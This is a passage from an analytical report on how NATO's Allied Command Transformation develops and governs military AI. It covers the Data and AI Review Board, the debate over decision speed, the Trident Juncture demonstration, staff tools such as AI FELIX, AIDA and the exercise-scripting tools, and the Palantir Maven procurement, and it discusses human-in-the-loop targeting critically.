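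The revision also lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that need NATO's attention. So three years after promising clear human responsibility, the members still had work to do on how to assign it when people and machines act together. They don't appear to have revised the strategy since. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, gives the 2024 version as the latest. It also mentions an Autonomy Implementation Plan from October 2022, but describes it only as a coherent approach that respects NATO's values and international law.

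### The Data and AI Review Board

Lanata's foreword did not specify who could stop an unsafe tool from entering use. The obvious candidate is the Data and AI Review Board, which defence ministers agreed on 13 October 2022 to create, according to NATO. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. ACT co-chairs the board with NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber.

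The board's first task was a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reported that work began on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of the year. NATO's policy timeline, updated in November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. The board may have finished the standard for internal use, but NATO doesn't appear to have published it.

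NATO describes the standard as a process standard, which would cover how a team develops and manages a tool, such as whether the team defined the tool's purpose and tested it for that purpose. A targeting program could meet the standard and still make bad recommendations in conditions that nobody had tested. Until the standard is in force, the main check is self-assessment, in which the people in charge of an AI project periodically report how well it follows the principles. The board's guidance is optional for member countries.

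The board's published functions do not include blocking a tool, and its founding text includes an instruction not to "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI at speed. ACT's role as co-chair is also awkward because the command builds its own AI tools. Its developers know where such tools fail, which is useful to a review body, but ACT has an interest in seeing its own tools approved.

### Whether faster decisions are better

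NATO's case for AI rests heavily on the decision cycle. Each side in a battle observes the situation, interprets it, decides and acts, and the side that finishes sooner can change the situation before the other has responded. If enemy guns move every twenty minutes, a headquarters can hit them before they move if it needs ten minutes to order a strike, but not if it needs thirty.

Missile defence is the clearest case for automation. Scherrenburg describes a system that activates by itself, within set limits, once all its components signal that they are ready. It can deal with more threats at once than a human operator could. The danger is a situation its designers did not foresee, such as an airliner in distress that flies like an attacker.

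Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, found that compressed timelines can cause cognitive problems for decision-makers. Under pressure, they may rely more on a machine's output, even when an enemy has corrupted it. The experts she consulted judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. People fall for phishing, have cognitive biases and lose skills as they hand tasks to machines.

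The Atlantic Council produced the report with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it, so the criticism does not come from a hostile outsider. Its evidence is expert opinion from interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, and Kunertova did not measure how many more mistakes officers make when they hurry. Others share the concern about haste. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

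The usual defense of AI is that it gives people more time to think. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument about office work, where a tool that sorts incoming documents cut processing time by 80% and freed staff for their core duties.

The reply can also hold in battle, depending on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. Suppose a decision takes six hours of analysis and two hours for the commander to weigh the options. If AI reduces the analysis to ten minutes, the commander can keep the full two hours and decide in just over two hours instead of eight. Human error becomes a greater risk if the headquarters cuts the commander's two hours to ten minutes, or expects the same commander to make ten such decisions a day.

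On the same web page, ACT defines NATO's "cognitive edge" as the ability to think, decide and act faster than adversaries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Europe should not simply copy this pursuit of speed but should build human judgement and deliberation into its systems before they enter service.

Better measurement would help settle the dispute. At a discussion covered in TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield*, Bovet Emanuel cited a Swedish-Norwegian exercise in which an AI planning tool was more efficient than its human users. But he treated speed, precision, reliability and users' mental load as separate questions, and wanted developers to define a measure for each before building a system. Another speaker, Tanel Tammet, said militaries still use AI too little to compare decision quality systematically.

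Kunertova's own remedies would preserve much of the speed. She recommends exercises with ambiguous data and faulty sensors, so that troops learn to question AI without losing tempo. She also wants allies to agree in advance what should trigger a response, and to delegate command authority before a crisis leaves no time to consult. Officials would then decide in calmer conditions, but they would be authorising responses to attacks they had not yet seen.

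## What the command built and tested

Most of the AI that ACT has built does office work. It sorts letters, answers questions about files and helps write scripts for exercises. Nearly all the published figures on these tools come from the people who built or use them, and no outside body appears to have checked any of the figures. The commanders' stated aims are much larger than any gain the command has reported.

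### Trident Juncture 2018

In May 2018, Defense One reported that Trident Juncture, a large NATO exercise in Norway that autumn, would include more than 20 AI-related experiments. The number of AI experiments was probably well below 20. In a fact sheet written that February, *Experimenting in Trident Juncture 2018* (2023), NATO Allied Command Transformation counted over 20 activities but did not describe them as AI. The examples that NATO (2018) gave during the exercise included autonomous systems for logistics, but also 3D printing in the field, a new command system for land forces and the response to a disease outbreak. NATO also mentioned medical projects for mass casualties, but not the AI care for wounded soldiers that Mercier had said needed no man in the loop.

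The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment ran a base defence demonstration near Værnes airport as part of ACT's programme and published detailed results in *Base defence demonstration at Trident Juncture 2018* (Mathiassen, Hyndøy and colleagues, 2019). Using blank ammunition, soldiers of the Norwegian Home Guard had to protect a harbour base from attackers who had landed by boat. A wildlife camera photographed the intruders, software recognised people in the picture, and an alarm reached the officer in the operations centre. The officer sent a small drone for a closer look and ordered two soldiers to open fire with remote-controlled guns. An unmanned vehicle then brought a third gun to a better angle, and four soldiers drove out to finish the fight.

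ACT had announced that "autonomous weapon systems" would show what they could do in force protection and supply (C4ISRNET, *Autonomous systems to play key role in NATO logistics drills*, 2018), but no weapon in this trial chose its own target.

| Equipment | What it did by itself | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olav, an armed ground vehicle | Drove along routes that a person had driven earlier | Chose its destination, aimed its gun and fired |
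| Odin, a patrol boat | Followed a planned route, tracked moving objects and pointed its camera at them | Planned the route and judged whether a vessel was a threat |
| Black Hornet, a 33-gram drone | Sent back video and its position | Flew it |
| Wildlife cameras | Recognised people in photographs and raised the alarm | Decided how to respond |

The team ran the demonstration live ten times in three days, and nine runs worked. In the last one, a communication error left the attackers in the wrong place. All ten runs followed the same script, so the attackers could not surprise anyone. The researchers therefore considered that they had only partly evaluated the system's operational value. The soldiers found it useful, but the radio link to the gun on the vehicle sometimes failed, which could be critical in a real fight.

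The researchers mainly wanted to show the concept to decision-makers, and they succeeded. Lanata, who had taken command seven weeks earlier, hosted about 90 visitors from NATO headquarters, including the North Atlantic Council and the Military Committee. Mathiassen and colleagues were especially grateful to ACT for helping to promote the event and attract important guests. That suits a command that relies mainly on persuasion, but the ambassadors saw a well-rehearsed performance.

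### Software for the staff

AI FELIX, the command's first widely used AI tool, began as a proposal that the command's leaders would not fund. Simon Purton, a mathematician at Norfolk, recalled in *NATO's First Machine-Learning Tool* (The Three Swords, 2024) that the leaders had very large ambitions and his idea was modest. He entered it in an internal innovation contest instead and won.

Purton wanted to reduce the workload of the staff who read the command's incoming mail. Two people at Norfolk handled 100 to 200 formal documents a day. They filed each one, labelled it with details such as author, subject and classification, and worked out whether anyone had to act on it. About 40 people did this job across NATO's command structure.

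The software fills in the labels for a new letter and suggests who should receive it. It combines rules from NATO's directives with machine learning. Its developers trained it on around 20,000 past documents because staff often have to make judgements that the directives don't cover.

Arnau Pons, who manages the product at ACT, said the team had compared the tool with people and found it no worse at judging what a document was and who should read it, and much better at filling in labels. He also said it cut processing time by 80%, a figure ACT has since repeated. The contractor CGI, which turned the prototype into a product for wider use, claims a cut of more than 90%, from five to ten minutes per document to 27 seconds.

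The two figures may measure different things. An 80% cut would leave one to two minutes per document, perhaps because that figure includes the time a person spends checking the result. Neither Pons nor CGI explained how they timed the work or gave an error rate. Still, the saving is plausible and useful. At 150 documents a day, the old method would take 12 to 25 hours of work, and an 80% cut would reduce that to between two and a half and five hours.

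Pons said the tool had moved people from in the loop to "on the loop", where they review the computer's recommendations. But if a letter waits until somebody approves its destination, that person is still in the loop. The ambiguity does little harm with mail, since a colleague can forward a misdirected letter, but NATO would have to define the person's role far more precisely if the computer were recommending targets.

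CGI had installed AI FELIX at 27 locations by autumn 2024. ACT has since added AIDA, which answers questions from files on NATO's classified network. If an officer asks which ports a plan relies on, the system searches hundreds of thousands of documents for relevant passages and passes them to a large language model, which writes an answer with citations. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely and lets the officer check the sources. The model can still misread a passage, though, and the officer can't tell from the citations whether the search missed a document.

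Pons hopes to add software agents that would research a topic, draft a briefing, check its facts and criticise its conclusions before an officer reviews the result. An officer who knows that software has already checked a briefing may be less inclined to question it.

The most ambitious of these projects is Political-Military Assisted Decision Making, which is meant to flag early signs of a crisis. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the system takes in reports around the clock from command systems and public sources. It compares them with an ontology, a structured map of how people, organisations and events relate to each other. For example, the map might record that a field hospital supports a Russian brigade. If one report mentions that the hospital is moving and another that a nearby railway has closed to civilians, the system could connect the two and warn that the brigade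 may be about to move.

This is close to the crisis prediction that Mercier wanted in 2018. The system adds its own inferences to the map, so an early mistake can lead to others. ACT's April 2025 description includes no figures on correct warnings or false alarms.

### Writing exercises faster

Vandier's most precise target for AI concerns exercises. He told Defense One in February 2026 that preparing a large scenario takes 60 people 18 months, and that he wants to do it with half the people in less than two months. If everyone works on it full-time, the work would fall from 1,080 person-months to fewer than 60, a more than 18-fold reduction.

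The schedule affects realism as well as cost. Vandier complained that planners cannot add anything new in the last three months. A script begun 18 months earlier may therefore feature drones that neither side in Ukraine still uses.

In January 2026, he made the Joint Warfare Centre, ACT's training centre in Stavanger, Norway, responsible for carrying out the project, AI in Audacious Training, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026). ACT's headquarters in Norfolk kept oversight. The tools run on Palantir's Maven. One drafts a storyline and a set of "injects", events such as a cyberattack on a port that force the participants to make a decision. Planners then edit the draft. Another tool proposes how the enemy responds to the participants' actions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026)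 says that exercise staff are still responsible for the design, and the project is working out how they should review and approve what the software produces.

By the summer, the tools worked well enough to try out. A small team from ACT's training centre in Poland used an AI agent to help generate events during the unscripted part of exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre tested automated scripting and enemy responses at another exercise, STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026).

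The centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, was enthusiastic but said the use of AI was "still at a baby stage" (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*). Assessing a large exercise afterwards takes 200 to 250 people, and von Butler thought AI could reduce that to 20 or 30. He said he had already seen the system speed up the work, but did not say by how much.

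In May, the two training centres were still developing a way to compare the new methods with the old ones. They were considering measures such as the time needed to write the list of events and the number of versions planners could produce. NATO Allied Command Transformation planned to test a first usable version during exercise STEADFAST DUEL in October 2026. The accounts of the earlier trials contain no measured saving to compare with Vandier's 18-fold target.

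Other things besides time are also worth measuring. If the same software helps a headquarters to plan and generates the enemy's moves, officers could become good at beating a simulated Russia rather than the real one. Experienced people playing the enemy would notice when the enemy's behaviour stopped being believable, but their jobs are among those that automation could reduce.

### Satellites and uncrewed boats

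SINBAD, a project with the American satellite company Planet Labs, uses AI to look for changes in military activity from space. Such software generally compares pictures of the same place taken at different times and might flag forty new trucks at a depot. An analyst still has to work out whether the trucks are there for an attack, an exercise or repairs.

In February 2026, Vandier presented SINBAD as something NATO was looking to use. By July it was one of ACT's priority projects. The command's *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) described SINBAD as helping to assess "visible change across areas of interest", but gave no figures on how much it detects or how often it raises a false alarm.

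Another ACT model came from the study of endangered birds. Talia Beech, a technical adviser at the command, built it to estimate where bird populations gather and how large they are, and then applied it to Russian forces. It looks for patterns in large movements and does not track individuals. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026), in June 2026 ACT was integrating the model into DELTA, a command system that more than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces use. Troops at the front were not yet using the model. It could influence where commanders look for targets, but it wouldn't select them.

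Vandier's favourite naval example of how NATO can move quickly is REPMUS, an exercise in Portugal that tests uncrewed vessels and other robotic systems. Defense One reported more than 70 "autonomous" systems at the 2024 exercise and more than 276 "unmanned" systems at a later one.

"Unmanned" and "autonomous" mean different things. An unmanned boat has nobody on board, but someone ashore may be steering it the whole time. Olav, Odin and the Black Hornet were all unmanned, but they ranged from a boat that could follow its own route to a drone with a pilot on the ground. Adding 200 remote-controlled boats to the 2024 exercise would have nearly quadrupled the unmanned count without making any machine more autonomous. It would be more informative to know how many vessels one operator can supervise and what a vessel does when it loses its radio link.

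The count shows that many countries and companies can bring equipment to the same place and run it together. That is an achievement for ACT, because much of its job is getting different countries' systems to work together.

### Maven Smart System NATO

ACT had little to do with the purchase of NATO's most important AI system. NCIA bought Maven Smart System NATO from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for use by ACO, six months after the alliance set out what it needed, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025) that the members agreed to buy it without competing bids. An official at Norfolk said the system would be demonstrated at that year's interoperability exercise, where NATO checks whether different systems can exchange data, but would not be officially tested alongside the other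 systems for technical reasons. ACT expected a larger role in 2026, and by then the Joint Warfare Centre was building its exercise tools on Maven.

Maven brings together data that used to sit in separate command systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a presentation from ACO's headquarters, describes how data from member countries, NATO units and public sources feeds into a model of how ACO operates and fights. Such a model can link a tank battalion to its commander, its fuel and its position. Applications for planning and targeting run on top of the model. Software can also pick out the units and places mentioned in raw intelligence reports and suggest how the enemy's forces are organized.

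Gustave also explained how AI in general can help match weapons to targets faster. A conventional program may need hours or days to calculate the best allocation. A neural network can discard most of the possibilities early, before the commander sees them, and find good allocations almost at once.

Public information on where a human approves a target comes mainly from Palantir. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, found in conversations with the company's staff that a person can approve a target in its software, which then makes the connection to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet link. In another example, the software sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

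Both cases have a human in the loop, but the pilot may know little about the target beyond what the software has sent and may have only seconds to decide.

Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said a human remains in the loop but the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. The customer therefore chooses how much to automate, much as Mercier expected in his fire-support network. These examples concern Palantir's software in general. NCIA listed targeting among the uses of NATO's version but did not specify who must approve a target.

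In June 2026, NCIA confirmed that Maven met all of ACO's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. The board's decision is the closest thing to an independent check in the evidence on these tools, but it covers the protection of secrets, not whether Maven recommends the right targets.

Everyone in ACO had access by the end of November 2026, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, said the generals and admirals were convinced but many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint, an attitude he considers dangerous. Some caution is reasonable, though, among officers who don't yet know how the system fails.

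### The dispute over Palantir

Vandier told Politico in May 2026 that Europe has no viable alternative to Maven, The European Conservative reported. Some government and military officials agree that no European product has the same scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. They may well be right, but NATO's purchase is weak evidence that they are, because no rival had the chance to bid.

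Critics worry most about dependence on the United States. When NATO announced the purchase, the allies were arguing over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Palantir has since given an assurance that neither it nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Palantir versichert Europa*. Germany's armed forces still do not use the software. The assurance also does not cover what would happen if Palantir stopped supplying updates and engineers. Maven would keep running but would gradually become less secure and less useful.

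Supplier lock-in would be a problem even if Palantir were European. NATO's best answer is that Maven is partly open. Access controls limit which users can see which data, and the system can run any AI model. It already uses ones from France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO could replace a language model fairly easily. Replacing Maven itself would be much harder, because the representation of how ACO fights, the custom applications and the habits of thousands of staff all depend on it. NATO could keep full control of its data and still find it very expensive to leave. Every exercise tool that the Joint Warfare Centre builds on Maven makes leaving more expensive.

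France and Germany agreed in summer 2026 to examine a shared European alternative to Palantir, starting from Arcadia, a French command platform that uses AI, according to TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. France's domestic intelligence service had already decided to replace Palantir with software from the French company ChapsVision, six months after renewing its Palantir contract. But German officials fear that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal notes described in TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that in November European defence ministries were still trying to reduce their reliance on Palantir.

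According to the German notes, Germany will have to exchange information with Arcadia even if it builds its own platform. If it does, NATO could have at least three such systems, one American, one French and one German, which would need to share targets and maps in a crisis. ACT would be responsible for making them compatible, but it can't compel members to apply its standards.
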